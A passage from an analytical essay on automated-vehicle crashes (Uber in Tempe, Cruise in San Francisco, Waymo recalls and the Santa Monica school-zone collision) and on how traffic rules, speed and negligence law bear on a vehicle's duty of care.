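Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and the company's training course used motorized dummies to simulate them. The median had a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway, which the city replaced with rocks after the crash. Herzberg was not hidden, so the assumption that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety lets a vehicle make, that no hidden pedestrian will behave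 unreasonably, would not have applied to her.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to include crossing outside a crosswalk among pedestrians' possible goals and to keep an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software recognized her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. Because that version improved both classification and prediction, the simulation can't show which improvement would have mattered more.

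### Suppressed braking and a distracted operator

Even with its poor predictions, the Volvo could have been travelling much more slowly when it hit Herzberg. When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

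After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision. It limited braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly braking could build up. If a crash was unavoidable within those limits, the software was designed to sound an alert and begin slowing gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

Rough estimates from the recorded speeds suggest that earlier or harder braking could have prevented the collision or made it less severe. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from the collision point and could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's limits. At 1.2 seconds, about 22 metres remained, and the car would have had to brake immediately at about 8.4 m/s² to stop in time. That exceeded Uber's limit, although police calculated that the car could average about 9 m/s² on that road. Braking at 7 m/s² from then on,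 with braking force building up as quickly as Uber allowed after the crash, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 23 mph and the impact energy by nearly two-thirds. Uber later removed the delay and let the software brake to reduce the severity of a crash.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on and varied the pedestrian's movement in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organization, a standard Volvo also avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

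The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. The operator looked down about 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn and rarely checked the videos that showed whether operators were watching the road.

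The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. The Tempe crash is good evidence that traffic rules can mislead a prediction system, but it does not show that this alone killed Herzberg. Several protections that did not depend on predicting her path also failed, either because they were switched off or because the operator was not paying attention.

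### Arizona's duty towards every pedestrian

The driver owed Herzberg due care even though she had a duty to yield. Another statute, the Arizona Legislature's *28-794. Drivers to exercise due care*, requires every driver to take due care to avoid hitting "any pedestrian on any roadway". It applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter, including the crossing rules. It also requires drivers to take proper precautions when they see a child or a confused or incapacitated person on the road.

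The driver's duty toward pedestrians is an open norm, but it clearly covers people away from crosswalks. An engineer who formalized only the pedestrian's duty to yield would have left out the part of the law that applied to the car.

### The collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco entered a crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. An empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and a Nissan with a human driver were setting off towards the crosswalk from the other side of the junction. The pedestrian crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her at 21.7 mph, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and then fled.

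Cruise (2024) released an investigation of the crash that includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The pedestrian landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The robotaxi was travelling at 18.4 mph in a 25 mph zone and did not command its brakes until 0.25 seconds before impact. It hit her at 18.6 mph.

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her completely if it had commanded its brakes at the moment she landed. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have reacted in time. It also suggested the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did.

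In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that the robotaxi had signs of danger even earlier. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. Koopman considers this a possible breach of California law, under which a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk "shall reduce the speed". But the law also lets the driver "take any other action" needed to protect the pedestrian, so a driver can arguably comply without slowing down.

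The software correctly predicted that she would clear the robotaxi's lane. But she was then standing in a live traffic lane with her way forward blocked, and Koopman points out that she might have run back across the robotaxi's path if she had noticed the Nissan. The software compared her predicted path and the Nissan's with the robotaxi's, but did not consider that she and the Nissan might collide. The danger came from a collision between two other road users, which a rule about the robotaxi's own speed, lane or signals doesn't describe.

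The San Francisco case is a less clear example of full compliance than Tempe. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated Cruise, it cited two reported crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of Cruise vehicles encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks. Whether or not the robotaxi broke a crosswalk rule, the most distinctive part of the harm came after it stopped.

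### A pullover with a pedestrian underneath

The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the pedestrian, with her underneath. It started moving again about a twentieth of a second later, dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph, and made its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

The software was pulling the car over to get it out of traffic. A car stopped in a live lane can be hit from behind or block ambulances, so pulling over after a minor crash is normally safer. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes the purpose of the post-crash manoeuvre as minimizing safety risks and other disruption. According to Koopman, Cruise was already in dispute with San Francisco over vehicles obstructing emergency responders and traffic, which would have made stopping in the road look even worse.

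After a crash, Cruise's software chose between pulling over and staying put according to the other party, the point of impact and the estimated severity. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, it should have stayed put. But just before impact, the car's roof and body hid most of the pedestrian from its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. The sensors detected only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and chose the less cautious response, pulling over.

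A second error then set the car moving. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pullover was supposed to end. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the location as a place to stop.

A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet, but it ended early because her body impeded a wheel and the software detected that the wheels were turning at different rates. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without investigating.

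The robotaxi was pulling over to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that, despite the name, the term means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash. The definition does not require the software to compare the risk of pulling over with the risk of staying put. With a person under the car, staying in the lane was clearly better, even if it blocked the road.

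Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars and updated the part that detects collisions and selects the response. It stated that a car with the update would have remained stationary. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with the old software once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. If the estimate is right, that much driving had only about a 5% to 40% chance of revealing the problem.

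A simulator that ends each run at the first contact, as BehaviorBench does, would have recorded the impact with the pedestrian but not the dragging that followed, the part of the event for which Cruise's software was most clearly responsible.

### Perception and specification

The two crashes involve different kinds of software failure. In a perception failure, the software misses an object, misclassifies it or puts it in the wrong place. In a specification failure, the software perceives its surroundings well enough, but the vehicle's rules, assumptions or priorities lead it to do the wrong thing. One way to distinguish them is to ask whether the vehicle would still have done harm if the software had perceived its surroundings correctly and nothing else had changed. If so, its specification was at fault.

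The dragging in San Francisco was mainly a perception failure by this test. Cruise's software already had a suitable response to a frontal collision with a pedestrian, and would have used it if it had perceived the collision correctly. A traffic rule against moving a car with somebody underneath would not have prevented the dragging, because the software did not detect that somebody was there.

The Tempe crash involved both a perception error and design choices about how the car should act when its perception was uncertain. The software misclassified Herzberg. Uber's engineers had also decided that the software should discard an object's tracking history when its classification changed, that the car should wait a second before braking, and that it should not brake hard if that would only soften an impact.

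A good specification can limit the damage from poor perception by making the cautious action the default. Cruise had done this in one respect. Its collision software treated every object that was not a motor vehicle as a possible person, so losing track of the pedestrian's classification did not affect the response. Uber's software assumed an unknown object was stationary and did not treat it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. Koopman proposes going further by requiring a remote operator's approval before a car moves when it has recently lost track of a pedestrian who was probably hit. That rule would probably have prevented the dragging without better sensors, but it would also leave some cars in the road for longer.

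### Poles, gates and floodwater

Traffic codes do not list every object that a car should avoid hitting. Human drivers hardly need such a list, but an automated vehicle has to distinguish a solid obstacle from a plastic bag or a pile of leaves. Waymo's recall reports to NHTSA show several ways this can go wrong. Because Waymo owns all the vehicles, each "recall" meant changing the software, the maps or the operating conditions.

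On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Nobody was hurt. SiliconANGLE's *Waymo issues another recall after driverless taxi crash* (2024) gives the speed as 8 mph and reports that the pole stood at street level, not on a kerb. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, states that such a collision could occur only when the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the driveable surface, the software gave the pole a low "damage score", the pole was in the car's intended path, and there was no other object nearby that the car would avoid.

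The filing does not define the damage score, but it was presumably an estimate of the harm from hitting an object. If so, the software had something like the severity term in a measure of risk, but its value was wrong. A planner that minimizes risk can drive into a pole if it rates poles as harmless. Waymo changed the software and added hard edges to the map near poles. A hard edge works much like a specific rule, because the car must stay on one side of it whatever the damage score is.

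Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and concerns collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had identified seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more. None caused an injury. Waymo attributes them to how the software detected the object or how it responded, so either perception or specification could have been at fault. Sensors can easily miss a thin chain across a driveway, and only better detection would fix that. If the software detected the chain and drove on anyway, the fault lay in its response. Waymo reports that new software significantly reduced the likelihood of these collisions but doesn't say which part it changed.

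The clearest specification failure occurred on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. Nobody was hurt.

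The software had detected that the water might be impassable, so it should have stopped the car even if it could not determine the depth. Slowing down is a sensible response to a shallow puddle. A reward based on the speed limit would, if anything, have rewarded the wrong behavior, because the car fell further below 40 mph as it slowed and entered the flood.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, used weather-related restrictions and map changes to keep them away from places and times with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall described the final remedy as still under development. The interim measures avoid the hazard without changing how the car responds to it, which seems reasonable as a temporary step, but they work only as well as Waymo can predict where floods will occur.

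A later recall shows that even a rule as specific as a closure sign does not help when a car fails to recognize the sign. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, describes cars that entered motorway construction zones. On six occasions in April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs because they did not recognize them.

On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes this to failing to recognize the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other motorway hazards, or both. The remedy for the 3,871 affected vehicles improves recognition of construction zones and gives them more priority over other hazards. It also makes a car slow down when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone.

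## Santa Monica 2026: a child struck below the speed limit

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who had been hidden until she hurried out from between two stopped vehicles. The car was going 17 mph in a 25 mph zone and braked hard as soon as she appeared. In the floods and construction zones that led to Waymo's recalls, by contrast, the hazard was in view and the cars mishandled it.

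### Forty feet past the sign

The fullest official account is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 a.m., the Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school on Pearl Street and turned left, empty, onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane for the stop sign at the junction. The girl got out of the last one through its right rear door, went round its front, and crossed the road behind a large SUV. The Waymo hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

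The Waymo stopped almost at once and stayed in its lane until a remote worker in Michigan, who had also called 911, directed it to the kerb. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, by contrast, had started moving again on its own with a pedestrian underneath.

The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. At a steady 17 mph, a car covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. The NTSB does not give the Waymo's speed inside the slower zone. In the local news report *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, Newton argues that the car was probably over the limit moments earlier.

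That is possible, but the 17 mph figure doesn't prove it. The car had just turned at a junction and may still have been gaining speed. It probably travelled about 7 metres between the end of the slower zone and where the girl appeared. A gentle acceleration of about 0.9 m/s² would have taken it from 15 to 17 mph in that distance. Newton also writes that investigators found no evidence of speeding, but the preliminary report contains no such finding. The Waymo may have complied throughout, or it may have broken a specific rule a second or two before the crash.

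A rule-based reward changes a lot at the end of the zone, though the chance that a child will run out from a line of cars can't have changed much in 40 feet. At 17 mph, the robustness of the speed limit is −2 inside the zone and +8 outside it.

### The question of appropriate caution

NHTSA opened a separate investigation on 28 January. According to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the investigation is meant to establish whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given how close it was to the school at drop-off time and that young pedestrians were present. The agency said a crossing guard and other children were nearby, and several vehicles were double-parked.

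Under California's basic speed law, a driver within the speed limit can still be going too fast for the conditions. Obeying the limit therefore doesn't settle NHTSA's question, which is close to an open-ended standard that already applies to every driver in the state.

The investigation covers the software's design as well as one car's behavior, and it extends to an estimated 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA expects to examine how the system is meant to behave in school zones "and neighboring areas", which is relevant to a crash just past the end of a slower zone. It will also examine compliance with posted speed limits and what the car did after the impact.

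The agency followed up with detailed questions, which Waymo reproduces in its reply. They cover how the company maps school zones and determines their speed limits, how its cars detect children and groups of children, and what relevant design changes it has made in the past three years or may make in the next 120 days. The answers about detection matter because software that cannot distinguish a group of children from a group of adults cannot slow down specifically for the children.

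Neither federal agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026. In its preliminary report, dated 3 March, the NTSB said it was still investigating every aspect of the crash. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal dated 9 November, mentions NHTSA's investigation of the crash but reports no outcome. The story is mainly about a different problem, Waymos passing stopped school buses, which violates a specific rule.

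### Waymo's comparison with a human driver

Waymo presented the crash as evidence in its favour in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), which states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that estimate is right, the car's quick reaction spared the girl a much harder blow, since an impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

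The company's post doesn't name the model. Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who analysed the Cruise crash, thinks the argument is along the lines of NIEON ("Non-Impaired, with Eyes always on the cONflict"), a simulated driver who is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo uses NIEON as a pass mark, comparing how well its own system and NIEON avoid collisions in the same test scenarios.

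The main ingredient of NIEON is a response time, which comes from data on human drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict arose. The model fits a straight line to these data:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

Ramp-up time is roughly how long the signs of danger take to build up. It is short when a child darts out and longer when a car ahead gradually slows, so the simulated driver reacts faster to the child. Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering the intercept, which is much like comparing against a group of human drivers who react faster.

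The 14 mph figure is plausible. If a human driver and Waymo's software both brake at 8 m/s² from 17 mph, the human would hit the girl at 14 mph instead of 6 mph if he started braking about a quarter of a second later. An alert person could easily be that much slower than a computer. But Waymo's post doesn't give the response time it assumed or the distance at which the girl came into view, and The Robot Report notes that the claim is hard to verify because Waymo has not released video. Peer review of the model doesn't show that the numbers Waymo entered into it within days of the crash were correct.

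A more serious objection applies even if the figure is right. The comparison puts the human driver in the same situation as the Waymo, presumably at the same speed. It therefore tests how quickly a driver brakes after a child appears, and assumes the driver was already doing 17 mph beside a queue of cars at a school. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, describes a child appearing from between vehicles in such a place as routine, "a Friday at school dropoff", and argues that the right comparison is with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to the visible risks beforehand.

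Koopman also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. That is a good reason not to treat reaction time as a measure of safe driving. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* draws the same distinction between a driver who is always attentive and one who slows down because a child might run out.

The car was travelling 8 mph below the speed limit, so it does not perfectly fit Koopman's criticism, which contrasts a careful human with a robot that "obliviously drives at the posted speed limit". He wrote that about a week after the crash, before the NTSB had published the limit. The low speed might have been deliberate caution, or the car might have been accelerating out of its turn. If it was caution, NHTSA still has to decide whether it was enough.

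Others compare the Waymo with the people who drive past schools, many of whom fall well short of NIEON. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, points out that Waymos keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many humans, and that a faster car would have hit the girl much harder. In Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*, Leonora Camner, a local parent who campaigns for safer streets, describes distracted and speeding human drivers as the most persistent threat to children. These are strong arguments for allowing robotaxis near schools, but they don't show that this one was going slowly enough.

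### What a lower speed would have changed

The published speeds are enough for a rough estimate of the speed at which the Waymo would have stopped in time. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* over a distance *d* slows from a starting speed *u* to a final speed *v* according to

v² = u² − 2ad

With the speeds in mph, the Waymo's braking removed 17² − 6² = 253 from the square of its speed. A car with the same deceleration and the same braking distance would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl if it had started at or below √253 ≈ 15.9 mph. For other starting speeds, the formula gives these results:

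| Speed before braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 25 mph (the limit) | 19.3 mph |
| 20 mph | 12.1 mph |
| 17 mph (the Waymo) | 6 mph |
| 16 mph | 1.7 mph |
| 15 mph | No impact |

A car driving exactly at the speed limit, with the Waymo's reaction time and brakes, would have complied with the limit just as fully but hit her with about ten times the energy. A car that had kept to 15 mph for another 40 feet would probably not have touched her.

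The threshold of 15.9 mph would change if the impact speed or starting speed differed from the figure used. Waymo gives 6 mph as an upper bound on the impact speed, although a copy of its federal crash report, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists the speed simply as 6 mph. If the true figure was 5 mph, the threshold would rise to about 16.2 mph. The starting speed is also rounded, and an error of half a mile per hour in it would move the threshold up or down by about the same amount.

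The estimate also assumes the same braking distance at every speed, but a slower car travels less far before its brakes act, which leaves it more room to stop. If the Waymo took 0.3 seconds to react and braked at 8 m/s², this effect alone would raise the threshold to about 16.2 mph. It would also make the impacts from 20 and 25 mph harder than the table shows.

The girl's timing is harder to allow for. She came from the car's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width. A slightly slower car would have arrived later and might have missed her without stopping. But a car that had slowed further back would have been in a different place when she set off, and they might have collided somewhere else or not at all. The calculation shows what braking could have achieved if the car and the girl had been in the same positions but the car had been moving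 more slowly. It can't show what would have happened that morning.

The same method can test Waymo's comparison with a more cautious human. Suppose the attentive driver takes 0.8 seconds to react and also brakes at 8 m/s². To hit the girl at 14 mph from a starting speed of 17 mph, that driver must have first seen her about 7.2 metres away. From the same distance, the driver could have stopped from any speed up to about 13.7 mph. Using any reaction time between 0.6 and 1 second changes this figure by less than 1 mph. So a person who reacted more slowly than the Waymo but approached at 13 mph because of the school traffic would probably not have hit her.

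### When slowing down is worth the delay

If automated vehicles crawled past anything that could hide a child, they would crawl nearly everywhere on many city streets. A three-mile trip takes a little over 7 minutes at 25 mph and 12 minutes at 15 mph. Other drivers would be stuck behind the car or tempted to overtake it, and passengers might go back to driving themselves. Some collisions would still happen, because a car travelling at 15 mph needs almost 5 metres to stop, with the same assumed reaction and braking. To avoid such slow driving, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety lets a vehicle assume that hidden road users will behave reasonably.

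Slowing down for one block adds much less delay. Driving 100 metres at 15 mph takes 6 seconds longer than at 25 mph, and less than 2 seconds longer than at 17 mph. The delay is the same on any street, but the benefit grows with the chance that somebody will run out. If a child is a hundred times more likely to run out near a school at drop-off time than on an ordinary street (an invented figure), slowing down there prevents a hundred times as much harm.

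A parked car alone is weak evidence that someone is about to step out from behind it, because most parked cars have nobody there. Double parking is somewhat stronger evidence, since it suggests that someone is loading, unloading or dropping off a passenger, but delivery vans double-park all day. Near a school at 8:30 on a Friday, a double-parked car very likely means children are nearby. In this case, NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB places it in a queue for the stop sign. The difference matters little, because a queue outside a school at that hour is also a sign that children may get out.

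The drop-off hour is probably the most useful cue, because software can get it from a map and a clock without having to recognize anything. The Waymo had also just let a passenger out in front of the school. A crossing guard is stronger evidence, since guards are posted where children are expected to cross. But the car has to detect the guard, and neither agency has reported whether it did. Other children nearby are a similar cue.

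These general cues mattered more than usual because the car may have had no specific warning about this girl. She got out on the side facing away from the Waymo, where her own vehicle would have hidden the opening door. Video might show her head above a bonnet or her feet below a bumper just before she emerged. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video to show what the girl was doing before then.

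Koopman suggested to Axios that a careful driver might also have avoided the street. A car passing through could have done that, but this one was taking a passenger to the school. To avoid the drop-off traffic, Waymo would have had to let the passenger out some distance away, which might have meant a longer walk across other busy roads.

A company could turn the most reliable of these cues into a rule, such as a cap of 15 mph within 200 metres of a school for half an hour around the start and end of the school day. A computer could easily check compliance, and the cap would have applied on both sides of the boundary on 24th Street. It would not cover a Saturday football match or a class trip to a museum, where the car would have to detect the children.

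## The duty of care that remains after the rules are obeyed

A driver who hits a child on a class trip outside a museum can still be liable even if the school speed cap did not apply there. The family would normally sue in negligence, the part of the law that compensates people for harm caused by carelessness. They would have to prove that the driver owed the child a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. In the United States, England and Germany, obeying the traffic rules helps the driver argue that there was no breach, but it doesn't settle the question.

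### Why a traffic statute is only a minimum

American courts often rely on the Restatements of Torts, summaries of case law published by the American Law Institute. Under section 288C of the second Restatement (1965), someone who complies with a statute can still be found negligent if a reasonable person would have taken additional precautions. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, traces this rule to an 1892 case about a railway crossing, *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives*. The railway had taken the precautions required by a safety statute, but the US Supreme Court held that this was not a complete defence, because neither legislators nor railway commissioners can fix in advance what ordinary care will require "in every particular case which may afterwards arise".

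Under section 16 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a court can find someone who complied with a statute negligent for failing to take additional precautions, but not for omitting a precaution that would have required breaking a statute.

Breaking a statute affects a finding of negligence more than obeying one does. Under section 14 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an unexcused violation is negligence in itself if the statute was meant to protect people like the victim from the type of accident that occurred. Section 15 excuses some violations, including those where compliance would have been more dangerous. California is more flexible about speed. Under a jury instruction reproduced in Nakase Law Firm's *Speed Limit (Veh. Code, § 22352)*, a driver who exceeds the limit is not necessarily negligent.

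Geistfeld explains why compliance counts for less with a comparison that courts use for product designs and, in substance, for ordinary carelessness. A precaution is necessary if

B < PL

where B is the burden of the precaution and PL is the foreseeable risk that it would remove. A statute often deals with only some of the risks that the duty of care covers. If lawmakers considered one risk, PL₁, and the situation also involves another, PL₂, then a precaution that the statute does not mention may still cost less than PL₁ + PL₂.

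The two streets from the earlier risk example illustrate this. Both had a 50 km/h limit, but the risk at 45 km/h was 0.0002 on the empty street and 0.0102 beside the school. Suppose that slowing to 30 km/h halves the risk on each street, and that the burden of the delay is 0.001 on the same scale (both figures are invented). Slowing down then reduces the risk by 0.0051 beside the school, about five times the burden, but by only 0.0001 on the empty street, a tenth of the burden. A reasonable driver would therefore slow down only beside the school.

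Negligence law contains something like a measure of risk, although juries don't calculate it. The third Restatement, as quoted in *Minnesota Negligence Law and the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (Steenson, 2011), lists three primary factors: how likely the harm was, how severe it could have been, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. A rule-based reward built on the speed limit includes none of these factors.

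Compliance can be enough when nothing about the situation is unusual. Geistfeld notes that courts in the early railway cases accepted it as a full defence if reasonable people could only conclude that the crossing was no more hazardous than most. The same reasoning would protect most lawful driving on most roads, but not when the driver has reason to expect more danger than the rule allows for. According to the North Carolina jury instruction in the UNC School of Government's *Speed Restrictions* (1988), driving below the limit does not relieve a driver of the duty to slow down further when a careful person would have done so to avoid a collision.

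### Two collisions on a green light

In England, a driver who falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver commits the offence of careless driving. Breaking a provision of the Highway Code, the official guide to the rules of the road, is not an offence in itself. But under section 38(7) of the Road Traffic Act 1988, either side in a court case may rely on a breach as tending to establish or disprove liability. The Code is evidence of what careful drivers do, and the court decides how much weight to give it.

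In *Joseph Eva Ltd v Reeves* (1938), a driver who entered a junction on green collided with one who had entered on red. The English Court of Appeal held that the driver with the green light was not negligent, because he could assume that cross traffic would obey the signal. He would have had to take reasonable steps to avoid the other vehicle only if he had actually seen it coming.

In *Radburn v Kemp* (1971), a cyclist entered a wide junction on green, and the lights changed before he got across. A driver then entered on his own green light and hit him. The court held the driver liable, because a green light does not entitle anyone to drive into a junction without checking that it is clear.

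Both drivers had obeyed the signal, but the first would have had to anticipate a violation, while the second only had to look for someone who was already there lawfully. A reward for obeying traffic lights would give both the same score.

American jury instructions are closer to *Radburn*. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Right-of-way not absolute* (2025) requires a person with the right of way to use ordinary care in exercising it, and the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 701. Definition of Right-of-Way* (2023) has a similar sentence. In British Columbia, speeding by a driver with priority counts as negligence only if it prevented the driver from taking reasonable measures to avoid the collision, according to *Knight v. Li*, a 2011 judgment quoted in Alexi's *What is the common law duty of a dominant driver*.

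### Trusting other people to obey

German courts call the idea behind *Joseph Eva* the trust principle (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*). Under it, road users who behave properly may trust others to do the same, unless there are concrete signs that they won't. Without a principle like this, a driver would have to slow down for every side road in case somebody ignored the stop sign.

California has a close equivalent, an instruction quoted in Plaintiff Magazine that gives everyone the right to expect reasonable care from others "unless he or she knows or should know" that they will not use it. Under this exception, Uber would have trouble arguing that it could expect pedestrians not to jaywalk, because its operators routinely met jaywalkers on the route of the Tempe crash.

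German law does not let drivers rely on others to follow the rules when those others are least able to do so. Section 3(2a) of the StVO requires drivers to behave towards children, older people and people in need of help in a way that rules out endangering them, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. Courts apply this duty when the driver sees such a person or has a specific reason to expect one. A queue of cars outside an elementary school at drop-off time, as in Santa Monica, would probably be such a reason.

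English law has no such clause, and the result can be harsher for the child. In *Moore v Poyner* (1975), a six-year-old ran out from in front of a parked coach and a car doing 30 mph hit him. The Court of Appeal held that the driver was not negligent. He would have had to slow to about 5 mph to be sure of avoiding the child, and the court thought the chance of a child running out at that moment was too small to require that. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) makes the same trade-off for hidden pedestrians. But the court weighed the chance against the burden of slowing down in one particular situation, whereas a planner applies its assumption wherever its software doesn't specify another.

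### The duty of care as an envelope

D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, try to turn the duty into requirements for a motion planner. They regard traffic law, including case law and the general duty of care, as a social contract. On this view, a vehicle that meets its duty to each road user has met its ethical obligations as well as its legal ones. They propose four principles:

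- **Principle 0.** Maintain the duty of care to every road user, and never breach the duty to one in order to resolve a conflict with another.
- **Principle 1.** Break a traffic rule only if this is necessary to avoid or soften an imminent collision, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, following the rule would cause greater harm, and nobody else's safety margin suffers.
- **Principle 2A.** Otherwise, obey explicit rules.
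- **Principle 2B.** Where a rule calls for judgement, choose manoeuvres that help traffic move, as long as they do not create an unreasonable risk.

Principle 1 follows the defence of necessity, which can excuse people who break the law to prevent a greater harm. Sometimes a driver doesn't need that defence. In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), the state's highest criminal court stated that a driver commits no offence by prudently leaving the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed.

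The planner applies these principles through three nested zones around the vehicle. If someone enters the outermost zone, the ride may become uncomfortable. The middle zone is the duty-of-care envelope, which marks the smallest distance to another road user that still satisfies the duty. The innermost is the collision envelope, which is little more than the vehicle's outline plus an allowance for sensor error. Only a predicted breach of the innermost zone justifies breaking a traffic rule.

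D'Amato and colleagues illustrate this with a pedestrian who suddenly enters the road when braking alone can't prevent a collision. If the oncoming lane is empty, the vehicle may cross a double yellow line to go around the pedestrian. If a car is coming and the swerve would enter that car's duty-of-care envelope, the vehicle must stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can to reduce the speed of impact. Neither RSS nor the UN cut-in clause includes this duty to soften an unavoidable impact.

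The second half of the example is open to question, because a vehicle can enter another driver's envelope without hitting the car. A measure of risk might well favour passing too close to the car over striking a pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues reply that the rule stops a crash from drawing in new people, and that vehicles cannot yet predict the outcomes of collisions well enough to weigh one against another. The second reply is stronger, but it would weaken as prediction software improves.

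Their rule for sensor failures would have helped in San Francisco. A vehicle that loses its view of its surroundings while predicting a collision must assume the hazard is still there, even if it can no longer locate it. A Cruise robotaxi that followed this rule, and detected that it had lost track of the pedestrian, would have had a reason to stay put.

The principles are much less specific about how fast to approach a hidden hazard. A child behind a van is not yet inside any envelope, so the speed past the van falls under Principle 2B, which favours keeping traffic moving unless the risk is "unreasonable". The paper doesn't define that term or give the size of the duty-of-care envelope. It holds that the RSS following distance is considerably larger than the legal duty requires. But RSS and R_G1 distances for the same speed can differ sixfold, so a manufacturer could defend a wide range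 of figures as its interpretation of the duty.

### Three kinds of expectation

Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, start from what road users expect of one another. Four of the seven researchers worked at Waymo. They call good driving "Drivership" and, building on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's work on social norms, distinguish three kinds of expectation:

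- **Empirical expectations** are beliefs about what people will do, which come from experience. Some drivers will be drunk.
- **Normative expectations** are beliefs about what people ought to do. Drivers ought to be sober.
- **Furtherance expectations** are beliefs about what people could do to improve the road system, beyond what others now demand of them.

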